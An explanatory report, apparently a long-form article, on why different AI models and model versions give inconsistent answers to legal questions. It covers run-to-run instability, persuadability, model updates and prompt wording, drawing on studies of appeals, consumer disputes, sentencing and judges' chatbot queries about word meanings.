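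When GPT-4o mini graded the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation (spread) of its scores was between 0.043 and 0.054, depending on the measure of quality. The standard deviation across the three graders was two to four times as large, between 0.100 and 0.221. The researchers repeated only GPT-4o mini's grading, so this comparison assumes that the other two models are about as stable.

Dalerci and colleagues then read the answers on which the graders differed most. On faithfulness, or whether an answer keeps to its source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score of the three for 90 percent of answers. It marked an answer down unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. Two caseworkers might differ in the same way if one required an employer's letter confirming the cut in hours and the other inferred it from payslips. The graders differed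 in more than strictness, since they often ranked the answers in different orders, and a strict grader and a lenient one can still agree on the order. Grading a summary differs from deciding a claim, and Dalerci and colleagues note that human graders typically agree about as poorly on such tasks.

On some legal questions, almost all the disagreement between models comes from their different leanings. In the contract study by Rizner and Krzus, GPT-5 recommended breach 100 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent, according to Vanderbilt Law School. If those rates are each model's probability of recommending breach on a single question, the two would disagree about 96 percent of the time, and instability would account for less than 4 of those percentage points.

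### Why one model's answers change

Suzuki's experiment is a useful guide to instability in current models because the task resembles a caseworker's. Each model read public documents about a blood glucose meter and stated whether they satisfied a regulatory requirement, did not satisfy it, or left the question undetermined, giving a reason and quoting its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 such prompts to seven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, five times on each of two days. Suzuki reached each model by two routes, such as Anthropic's own service and Amazon's cloud platform, for a total of 14 combinations. In 12 of the 14, at least one verdict changed between runs. Within a single day, the number of prompts whose verdict changed ranged from 0 of 70 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 18 of 70 for GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's platform.

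One requirement was a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted a study with ten meters and answered that the manufacturer had met the requirement. In another, it quoted a different study from the same document, with five meters and two repeats of each test, and answered that the manufacturer had not. In the other three runs that day, it answered that the matter could not be determined. The quoted evidence often changed even when the verdict did not, so two officials who receive the same verdict may read different evidence for it. On Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts and the passages it cited on 23.

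Part of this variation comes from rounding, which can change with how a busy server groups requests. To isolate that cause, Suzuki ran an open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server and sent it requests from eight sources at once. With software that kept the arithmetic the same regardless of grouping, all 350 answers matched those from an earlier run in which requests arrived one by one. Without that software, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict on 5. The software made the job take 18 percent longer. Suzuki's company built this repeatable system, and nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the result.

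Hardware can also change a model's answers. When Suzuki moved the system to a different type of processor, 30 verdicts changed among 650 cases in which the model had received the same prompt. Two courts running the same model could get different answers only because they had bought different chips.

Sampling is in principle a larger source of variation. Eight of Suzuki's 14 combinations rejected a temperature of 0, and the four from Google accepted the setting but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0 without first writing out its reasoning. Its verdict still changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's service, which fits Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's finding that answers to hard legal questions are unstable at that setting. The same version changed no verdicts through Amazon's platform, though this difference is small enough to be chance. The full text varied on 31 prompts by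 one route and 2 by the other, which is too large a difference to be chance.

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an early random choice can change the direction of the argument. Yet Suzuki found that with reasoning at its lowest setting, the number of prompts with changed verdicts rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and service that allowed the adjustment. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's service, the number rose from 14 to 42 of 70.

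Repeated runs can also differ in which legal questions they find in a document. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in a set of tax judgments twice. The first run produced 78 issues and the second 83, with 63 in common. On a measure of overlap where identical lists score 100 percent, the two runs scored 78 percent and two human experts scored 88 percent. For the legal sources attached to each issue, the runs scored 73 percent and the experts 97 percent. People vary more than models on some legal questions, but apparently not on this kind of careful extraction.

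### Why models lean different ways

Random variation cannot explain why GPT-5 always recommends breach while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly ever does. Such consistent differences can arise at either of two stages of training. A model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. If one company's collection contains more American contract law and another's more consumer advice, the models may associate the same facts with different conclusions. The company then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or other models. Raters who reward caution will produce a model that tends to advise caution, even on questions no rater saw.

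Outsiders can measure a model's leanings but can rarely trace them to a particular decision by its developer. Dalerci and colleagues also scored how well developers documented the 39 models in their benchmark. The average score for documentation of training and data was only about half the available marks.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts developers' choices into three kinds by how much the developer knows about their effects, though most real decisions mix all three. A developer makes an intentional choice to change the model's behaviour in a known way, for example by adding training that reduces bias. A conventional choice follows custom or convenience, as when everyone uses the same popular technique without checking whether it suits the task. Such choices make different companies' models behave more alike. An arbitrary choice has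 effects that nobody can predict before training. The standard example is the random seed, a number that fixes the random steps in training, such as the order of the examples. Two models that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate and still give some people different answers.

A company makes many such choices again with every update, and a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Suzuki tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on two days through both of Google's routes. Each day, the model gave the same verdict in all five runs of a prompt. But the verdict changed from the first day to the second on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other. Suzuki tested the service from outside and could not determine the cause. An agency that tested the model on only one day would have missed these changes.

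### Documents and surrounding text

The search step in a legal research product can give two judges different documents for the same question. Some common search software ranks documents by approximate methods to save time. When Suzuki rebuilt one such index from identical data in Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. The program's keyword rankings also shifted after someone added a document and then deleted it. Two judges who use the same product on different days could therefore receive different precedents even if neither the law nor the model has changed.

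Adding material to a prompt can change a model's answer even when the prompt already contained the relevant rule. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chatbot's reply had broken a rule, first giving them only that rule and then a longer set that included it. One reply told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and did not suggest asking a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified this as a violation of a rule on regulated advice when given the rule alone, but not when given the whole set. Almost all such reversals were toward leniency, and every model tested became less consistent as the set grew. If benefit rules have the same effect, a caseworker who pastes in one regulation and a colleague who attaches the entire manual could get different answers about the same claim.

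Repeating an unchanged prompt will not reveal how sensitive a model's answers are to the way a request is configured. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, 30 questions about contracts in four configurations, three times each. The model gave the same answers every time within each configuration, but 8 of the 30 answers changed between the second configuration and the third. Accuracy fell from 83 percent in the first configuration to 67 percent in the third. On 4 questions the model gave the same wrong answer all twelve times, which a test of consistency alone would have counted as a success.

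The choice of model may still matter more than the wording of the request. Dalerci and colleagues tested 15 models with three prompts for summarising EU legal documents. A typical model's overall score differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. The comparison somewhat overstates the relative importance of model choice, since it covers only three prompts but 15 models, including some very small ones that no agency would be likely to choose.

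### Equally accurate models that disagree

An agency can't always avoid the problem by testing the models and buying the most accurate one, because tests often don't identify a single best model. On the German benchmark's question-answering tasks, the margin of error was too wide to separate the top-scoring model from 15 others. Models with equal scores can also make different mistakes. Two models can each decide 80 cases in 100 correctly and be wrong about different people. Yet people often take equal benchmark scores as a sign that models are interchangeable, as Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks*.

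Researchers use the term model multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate overall but differ on individual cases. Under Ganesh and colleagues' definition, the person choosing a model first lists the performance measures that matter, sets a tolerance for each, and keeps the models whose differences fall within every tolerance. Multiplicity exists if those models still differ by more than a set amount in some other respect, such as their predictions for individuals. Disagreement between a good model and a bad one does not count, because nobody would have a reason to choose the bad one.

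How much equally good models disagree varies by task. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied this in Catalonia's prisons, where staff have used a risk assessment system called RisCanvi since 2009. The system estimates whether a prisoner will return to prison within five years of release, and judges consider its results when they rule on parole. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build and test replacements, which were simple scoring systems, not language models. Each awarded points for up to 43 facts about the prisoner, such as level of education, and predicted a return to prison if the total passed a threshold. They found 78 models with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups.

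The researchers then applied all 78 models to the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time, and nearly 70 percent of people received the same prediction from every model.

Equal accuracy did not guarantee this result. Ten models could each be wrong about 30 of 100 prisoners. If they are all wrong about the same 30, they never disagree, because there are only two possible predictions and so all the wrong predictions about a person are the same. If the errors are spread evenly, three models are wrong about each prisoner and seven are right. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 3 × 7 = 21 of those pairs disagree about each prisoner, so two models picked at random would agree only 53 percent of the time. Singh and Castillo proved that an even spread of errors always produces the lowest agreement.

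In Catalonia the models' errors overlapped heavily, so they agreed far more than in the worst case, even though the points they awarded for the same fact varied considerably. They disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their design requirements contributed to the agreement. One requirement, for example, excluded any formula that raised a prisoner's risk score because of progress in rehabilitation, including some that were accurate enough. Earlier studies, including some of the American risk tool COMPAS, selected models on accuracy alone and frequently found much more disagreement.

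Even so, for about 30 percent of the people released, the prediction depended on which of the 78 models the prison service might have adopted. Two randomly chosen models would give one of these people different predictions roughly three times in ten. Because the models' errors overlapped, many people also received the same wrong prediction from most or all of the models.

Language models from different companies could well disagree more than this. The 78 scoring systems learned from the same prison records, used the same list of facts and combined them with the same kind of formula, whereas two companies' language models can differ in all those respects. Shared habits among developers, however, tend to reduce disagreement. An agency cannot learn which effect is stronger from equal benchmark scores, so it would have to compare the models' answers on its own cases.

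Singh and Castillo propose to resolve the disagreements in the prisoner's favour by using the lowest of the 78 risk scores. Among people released in 2019 who did not return to prison, this policy wrongly labelled 28 percent as likely to return, compared with 43 percent for an ordinary scoring model of the same type. However, it missed 31 percent of those who did return, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary model. The researchers defend the policy partly by arguing that the assessment is punitive, so an overestimate harms the prisoner. Benefit claims are not punitive, although a wrongly refused claimant also suffers. Taking the more favourable answer for each of the 100 claims in the table would grant 15, one more than model A and three times as many as model B.

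## Disagreement about who should win a case

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models which side should win in each of 500 hard cases. Companies have since replaced those 2024 models, but later researchers have reused the cases and the method.

### Five hundred split appeals

Three judges usually decide a US federal appeal. If one dissents, competent lawyers have read the same file and disagreed, so a split decision is a convenient sign of a hard case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 500 split decisions. They left out very short ones, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also left out disputes under state law, because it differs from state to state.

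The models read a rewritten version of each case instead of the judges' opinions. The opinions are public, so they were almost certainly in the models' training data, and the models might have recalled who won. OpenAI's o1 model wrote each version in about 665 words and changed the names. Three paragraphs gave the facts, and two more gave the best arguments for each side. o1 was instructed to make the two sides equally strong and not to hint at the result.

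Blair-Stanek and Van Durme sent each text 20 times to each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at temperature 0. They asked the model to think step by step and then name the party that should prevail. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the others.

| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
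| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results, and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case, two lawyers and the director of a recovery programme wanted the names of people charged with traffic and alcohol offences, to advertise to them by post. Colorado had barred the use of its records for this purpose. Under US law, such a limit on commercial speech must be no more extensive than necessary. Whether the state or the advertisers won depended on whether the model found that Colorado had met this standard. GPT-4o gave its more common answer in 12 of 20 runs, Claude in 11 and Gemini in 10.

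The models agreed with each other more often than any of them agreed with the court. GPT-4o and Claude agreed on 79 percent of answers, GPT-4o and Gemini on 72 percent, and Claude and Gemini on 70 percent. If each model had favoured the two sides about equally often, these rates would correspond to kappas between 0.40 and 0.59.

Some of the remaining disagreement arose because each model sometimes changed its own answer between runs. Claude did so on 10.6 percent of questions. Even if its answers had split evenly on all of those, two runs of Claude would have disagreed on only about 5 percent of all questions. The same calculation gives about 25 percent for Gemini, and the average of the two is 15 percent. Claude and Gemini disagreed with each other on 30 percent of questions, so different leanings must explain at least roughly half of their disagreement. The share is probably well above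 half, because on many of Gemini's unstable questions almost all of its 20 answers were the same.

The summaries may have made the models look more alike than they are. Despite its instructions, o1 could have made one side's case slightly stronger. That would have pushed all three models toward that side, but not the court, which had the full record. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest this as one reason the models agreed with each other more than with the court. The other reason they suggest is that companies train their models on similar legal texts by similar methods.

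Which explanation is right matters to an official who gives the models a complete file. If the models agreed because they had learned from similar texts, they should agree on the complete file too, but if they agreed because o1 had slanted the summaries, they could disagree more often. They would also have to pick out the relevant facts themselves, and they might pick different ones. A second set of summaries, written by a different model, would help to show which explanation is right.

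The low agreement with the courts is less worrying than it looks, because the judges had split on every case. Nobody should expect a model to match the majority in such cases much more than half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected a good model to do slightly better than chance, since the winning arguments were probably a little stronger. GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance, and Gemini did slightly worse.

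### When one side argues better

Each of those summaries gave both sides' arguments in the same even-handed voice, but real disputes are seldom presented that way. A tenant may write her own letter while the landlord hires a lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of the advocate affects newer models. They argue that a judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply side with whoever argues best.

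The study used 15 split decisions: five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's set, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less room for reasoning, then acted as judges and made about 24,000 decisions. For each decision, the judge model received the facts, the legal question, and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

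The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If a judge model ignored the quality of the arguments, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that result. If two advocates meet in *n* cases and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, it is

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| ÷ 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and the other wins 25, the score is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins.

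All 20 set-ups were persuadable to some extent. In the most unequal pairing of advocates, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won about 63 percent of cases when GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the judge and about 90 percent when DeepSeek's chat model was. It won between 66 and 79 percent when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1. The choice of model therefore matters more to claimants who argue badly, who are at a much greater disadvantage when an official consults DeepSeek's model than when one consults Gemini.

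The facts and the law still mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a statistically clear preference for one side in 13 of the 15 cases, whichever advocates appeared, but that side had won in court in only six of those 13. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 also preferred the actual winner only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. So newer models often firmly prefer one side in cases that divided the judges.

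A low persuadability score can mean that a model strongly favors one side of a case, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, the model picked a different winner in 58 percent of cases, about what random answers would produce. When it was given an argument for only one side, it changed its original answer 82 percent of the time. An agency would be wrong to choose this model because it seemed hard to sway.

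Reversing the order of the arguments, which has no legal significance, also changed some of the leading models' results. The winner changed in 11 percent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro because Google had withdrawn the earlier model before the follow-up test. It changed in 14 to 17 percent of cases for GPT-5.1 and 16 to 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the reasoning setting.

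Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters for almost every model, but their evidence is stronger for some models than for others, because a model's answer can change between runs even when the order stays the same. In a test without any arguments, Claude at its higher reasoning setting gave its usual answer 97 percent of the time. At that rate, two runs would disagree in 3 to 6 percent of cases, far fewer than the 18 percent in which its answer changed when the order did. Gemini at its higher setting gave its usual answer 92 percent of the time, so two runs would disagree in 8 to 15 percent of cases. That instability alone could explain why Gemini's answer changed in 11 percent of cases when the order did.

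Officials can also get different results by arguing with the model. Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case on the facts alone and then gave it an argument for the other side. When they put the argument in a fresh prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting switched sides 11 percent of the time. When the prompt also included Claude's first answer, as it would in a continuing chat, Claude switched 55 percent of the time. GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning switched less often when the prompt included its first answer, 11 percent of the time compared with 17 percent in a fresh prompt. An official who argues for a view in a continuing chat is therefore more likely to get agreement from Claude than from GPT-5.1.

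The same style of argument may also work with one model and not another. The side that made more separate points won 59 percent of the time before one version of the small model Qwen3-8B, but only 43 percent before one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Suttle and Lillis did not assign the number of points at random, so these results do not prove that adding points would help a party before Qwen or hurt it before Gemini.

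The experiment did not test human judges, so its results do not show that models are easier to sway than judges are. It did include a small test in which two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, a kappa of 0.12. Neither rated GPT-4o's arguments the weakest, although the judge models consistently found them the least persuasive.

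### Consumer disputes and the burden of proof

Most officials spend little time on questions that would split an appeals court, so a test on small consumer claims comes closer to their ordinary work. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, an online service that picks a panel of jurors at random from volunteers. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean report in Wolters Kluwer that they and Kleros researchers gave language models 99 of these disputes, along with the instructions and decision rules the human jurors had received.

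Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 14 disputes and ChatGPT 5.5 in 3, so Claude's total was closer to the human jurors'. The two models must have disagreed on at least 11 disputes, and on 17 if they never ruled for the same customer. Depending on the overlap, kappa would be between slightly below zero and 0.32.

The researchers next ran the same disputes through Claude Opus 4.8, the version that followed Opus 4.7. The totals they report produce this table:

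| | Opus 4.8: customer wins | Opus 4.8: Lemon wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: customer wins | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.7: Lemon wins | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 99 |

The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 of 99 disputes, or 88.9 percent. By chance they would have agreed on (14 × 5 + 85 × 94) ÷ 99², or 82.2 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.889 − 0.822) ÷ (1 − 0.822), or about 0.37. The update changed only 11 results, but it reversed 10 of the 14 customer wins. It also left Claude's total of customer wins closer to ChatGPT's than to the earlier version's.

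One of the reversed disputes concerned a payment of about $60 to an online payment processor, made with a Lemon card that had been dormant since 2022. The customer said the payment was unauthorised and pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking them to it.

Opus 4.7 treated these facts as strong initial evidence of fraud, which Lemon had failed to answer, and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also considered Lemon's defence weak, but ruled for Lemon, reasoning that customers must still prove their own case. The money had gone to a legitimate processor, which it thought suggested a data breach at another company rather than a failure by Lemon.

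The versions agreed on most of the facts but differed on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Lemon showed nothing, so it should have lost if the company must show that its customer authorised a payment, but it could still win if the customer must show that the company was at fault. Ast and colleagues found the same pattern in the other reversed disputes. Opus 4.8 required documentary proof from whoever made the claim, and it interpreted ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour.

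A change like this could affect a benefits office more than a random error would. Many claimants have incomplete papers, and an update that made a model stricter about missing evidence would disadvantage all of them at once without affecting claimants whose files are complete.

The test was limited to 99 disputes, all involving the same company. With so few disputes, the true rate of changed results could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 19 percent. The authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Ast is the chief executive of Kleros, George is its research director and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros sells decisions by panels, and the article recommends panels of models. But the authors have made their data available for others to check.

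The article also mentions no repeated runs, so some of the 11 changes may be due to variation between runs rather than the update. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of updates to models that grade other work, shows how large this variation can be. It compared rankings on a scale where 1 means identical. When a version of Qwen ranked the same items twice, the two rankings scored about 0.7. The old and new versions scored 0.61 against each other, so most of the apparent change would have occurred without any update. The update mattered more for another model, Gemma, whose versions scored 0.70 and 0.82 against themselves but only 0.51 against each other.

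Instability alone is still unlikely to explain the Kleros result. If the two versions of Claude had the same probability of each answer in every dispute, a change in the customer's favour would be as likely as a change in Lemon's. Eleven changes would then split 10 to 1 or more unevenly only about 1.2 percent of the time. The reasons the versions gave also fit a real difference in how they treat missing proof.

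*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which did repeat its runs, supports this reading. It had six recent models apply written rules to customer-support conversations in Korean. Given the same request three times, five of the six scored 0.85 or higher on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers. Between models from different companies, the average kappa was 0.71 when the rules were in English and 0.55 when they were in Korean. Asking the models to write out their reasons before the verdict raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.64. Even then, models from different companies agreed with each other less than most models agreed with their own repeated answers.

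### Criminal sentences

Two models can both convict a defendant and still propose very different punishments. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 models sentence defendants in Chinese cases. They created 177,100 versions of the facts from 1,100 court documents by changing one fact at a time that should have made no difference, such as the defendant's gender or the level of the court. At temperature 0, the sentence changed more than 15 percent of the time on average.

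This figure measures something different from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's. They used identical prompts in every run, while the prompts of Hu and colleagues differed by one irrelevant fact. The sentence length might change because the model responded to that fact or because its answer would have varied anyway. The figure also counts a one-month change the same as a five-year change. *Generative Gap Filling* argues that the legally important number is how often the final verdict flips, which can't be calculated from a count of all changes in sentence length.

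Hu and colleagues looked for bias by checking whether the changes tended to go in one direction. Random variation should lengthen about as many sentences as it shortens. In 14 of the 15 models they tested at temperature 0, more facts had a consistent effect than chance would explain. When gender made a difference, women generally received lighter sentences, and when household registration did, defendants registered in rural areas tended to receive heavier ones. Earlier research had found both patterns among human judges.

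The models whose sentences changed most often had fewer detectable biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that random variation can hide a bias. An agency that tested only for discrimination might therefore prefer an erratic model to a consistent one.

On average, the models' sentences differed from the courts' by more than five years. With errors that large, two models could differ by years over the same defendant, but the study compared each model only with itself and with the courts. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the figures are a poor guide to what an official would get from a leading model today.

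### Easy cases and hard cases

Models disagree much less when the law gives a clear answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The defendant's character had influenced the judges to some extent, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

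Posner and Saran then gave GPT-5 a problem from an experiment with 61 federal judges. A car accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and a judge in a third state had to decide which of the two states' laws applied. Some versions supplied a firm rule for choosing and others a flexible standard. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally expected answer every time, so an official would have received the same advice from either model. Some other models made errors, which shows that models can disagree even in an easy case.

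The judges' departures from the expected answer were not necessarily mistakes, because a flexible standard invites discretion and Posner and Saran counted any departure from a formal reading of the law as an error. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner compared the models to law students, who also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

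GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never disagreed about the car accident, whereas the models in the first experiment disagreed on 21 to 30 percent of answers about the split appeals. This suggests that models disagree mostly in hard cases. The two experiments used different models and tasks, however, so the difficulty of the cases may not explain the whole difference.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three people answered the same questions about court opinions. The models could choose "unknown" instead of taking a position. Every model did so more often when the people had split two to one than when they had agreed, and most often when all three had given different answers.

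But a model can answer consistently even when a case is hard for lawyers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 split appeals. The three models also gave inconsistent answers to mostly different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would have expected if the models' instability were unrelated. An official who asks one model a question five times and gets the same answer each time has therefore learned little about what another model would say.

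Models can give different answers even in simple cases. The dispute over the $60 charge was simple, but evidence was missing, and the versions gave different answers about who should bear the consequences. According to Vanderbilt Law School, every model in Rizner and Krzus's study of contract advice correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, but the models differed on whether to keep the contract anyway. A case that looks routine to a caseworker can still depend on a choice of this kind.

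The number of people affected depends on how many hard cases an office handles. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 benefit claims are hard, and that two models disagree only on a quarter of those. The choice of model would matter for 12 or 13 claimants in 1,000, and a test on a random sample of 100 claims would probably find one disagreement or none. But if caseworkers consulted a model only about claims they found hard, the choice of model would change the advice in about a quarter of consultations.

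## Disagreement about the meaning of words, contracts and standards

Officials often ask a model what a word in a statute or contract means, which is a narrower question than who should win. Two models can agree on a definition and still disagree about whether it covers the facts. For example, two caseworkers using different models might get nearly the same definition of "good cause" but opposite answers about whether a one-third cut in hours qualifies.

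### Judges who asked about words

In May 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline for a customer, a child was later hurt on it, and Snell wanted his insurer to cover the claim. His policy covered landscaping but did not define the word. Judge Kevin Newsom spent hours studying dictionaries and photographs of the site without settling whether the installation was landscaping.

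One of Newsom's clerks then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The answer described changing the visible features of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths and fences as well as plants. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a longer but similar definition. The two chatbots differed more when Newsom and his clerk asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be. Bard answered that it depends on whether one uses a broad or a narrow definition, and called the question "a matter of opinion", as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Newsom describes only one answer to each question from each chatbot, so it is unclear whether Bard would have hedged again if asked a second time.

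None of this affected the result. Snell lost because he had stated on his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment, and the appeals court did not decide what "landscaping" means. The trial judge had ruled, after reading dictionary definitions from both sides, that Snell's work was not landscaping. ChatGPT's answer to the direct question supported the opposite conclusion.

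In *United States v. Deleon* (Eleventh Circuit, 2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Judge Rosenbaum counted at least five appeals courts that required more than a pointed gun and five, including her own, that did not.

Newsom asked Claude twice in a row for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" and was unsettled to get two slightly different answers. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, always in a new chat. The length, layout and examples varied, but all 30 answers described restraint by bodily contact, a device or some other physical barrier. None mentioned pointing a gun. Newsom concluded that the variation was harmless and even encouraging, because people asked the question on the street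 would also use different words to express a common core of meaning.

The variation would matter more in a case with slightly different facts. Four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking someone's path as a physical restraint, while none of the answers from GPT-4o or Gemini did. Rosenbaum cites two appeals courts that upheld longer sentences for armed robbers who had also blocked a victim's path or the doors of a bank. A judge in such a case who asked one model once might not have received a definition that matched the facts. The answers did not affect the outcome in *Deleon*, because precedent required the court to uphold the longer sentence.

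The judges in *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 District of Columbia case about a dog left in a hot car, asked ChatGPT about what people commonly know rather than the meaning of a word. *Generative Gap Filling*, by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, reports that the majority and the dissent cited competing ChatGPT queries on whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. Judge Howard wrote a third opinion that agreed with the majority's result and weighed the risks that judges' use of AI poses to courts.

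Both sides in *Ross* used the same product, so they probably disagreed more about what to ask it and what an answer could prove than about the model itself. A chatbot's answer that hot cars are dangerous to dogs can be correct without showing that ordinary people know it.

### Changing the question

Critics of using models to interpret law have mostly tested what happens when the prompt changes. Harvard Law School reports that in an especially large test, Carissa Chen, a student of economics and law, put 100 historical questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models. She made more than 800,000 queries, an average of at least 500 for each pairing of model and question.

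Chen found that irrelevant text could change a model's answer. Telling a model that "Red is the best color in the world", for example, influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable. She also warned that the same commercial model might answer the same question differently a few months later. She argues that a person would probably answer the tomato question the same way in six months. Giving every judge the same prompt would solve the problem of irrelevant text, but not the problem of models changing over time. Harvard's account does not give how often answers changed, which makes it hard to compare the models with people.

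At the event where Chen presented her results, Newsom said that judges should not ask a chatbot to decide the question in the case. He would ask only for the general meaning of a word. Joel Erickson, who helped Chen design the experiment, agreed that researchers should test general questions too, but expected the answers to be just as inconsistent. Newsom's 30 queries in *Deleon* partly support his view, though they covered only one phrase.

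The legal scholar Jonathan Choi measured the effect of wording more directly in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He took five disputes from an earlier article by Arbel and Hoffman and generated 2,000 paraphrases of each. He concluded that models' judgments were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of turning the model's output into an answer.

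Arbel and Hoffman used Choi's published figures to estimate how often rewording the question reversed GPT-4.1's verdict. Based on their estimates, two judges who worded the question differently would get opposite verdicts with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of paraphrases that reverse the verdict. The same formula applies to two runs of one prompt.

| Dispute | Paraphrases that reversed the verdict | Chance that two paraphrases disagree |
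|---|---|---|
| A | at most 1.8% | at most 4% |
| B | at most 3.0% | at most 6% |
| C | 2–9% | 4–16% |
| D | 28–52% | 40–50% |
| E | 31–47% | 43–50% |

All the results in the table come from GPT-4.1, so these disagreements would remain even if every court used that model. The wording of the question hardly mattered in disputes A and B, but in D and E, two judges who each worded it their own way would disagree nearly half the time.

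These estimates depend on how the researcher reads the model's answer. Choi used two methods, one based on the probability of the answer's first token and the other on a measure of confidence. For one dispute, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the answer reverses on at least 28 percent of paraphrases under the first method and at most 3.5 percent under the second. They also cite research in which the first token often did not match the answer the model then wrote.

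Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) also measured the models' answers by the first token in *Prompting from the bench*, a later version of *Not ready for the bench*. They compared this measure by hand with the models' written answers and found it more robust for their questions. They tested 138 insurance disputes, far more than Choi did, but used fewer wordings of each. Each dispute depended on the meaning of a term. In one, a driver claimed for a damaged GPS system under a policy that covered the car's "accessories".

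The researchers asked about each dispute in nine formats. In one, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and in another they reversed the order to "no or yes". In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was, or was not, covered. They put the questions to 14 open-weight models and GPT-4, and compared the answers with those of 1,338 people in an earlier survey.

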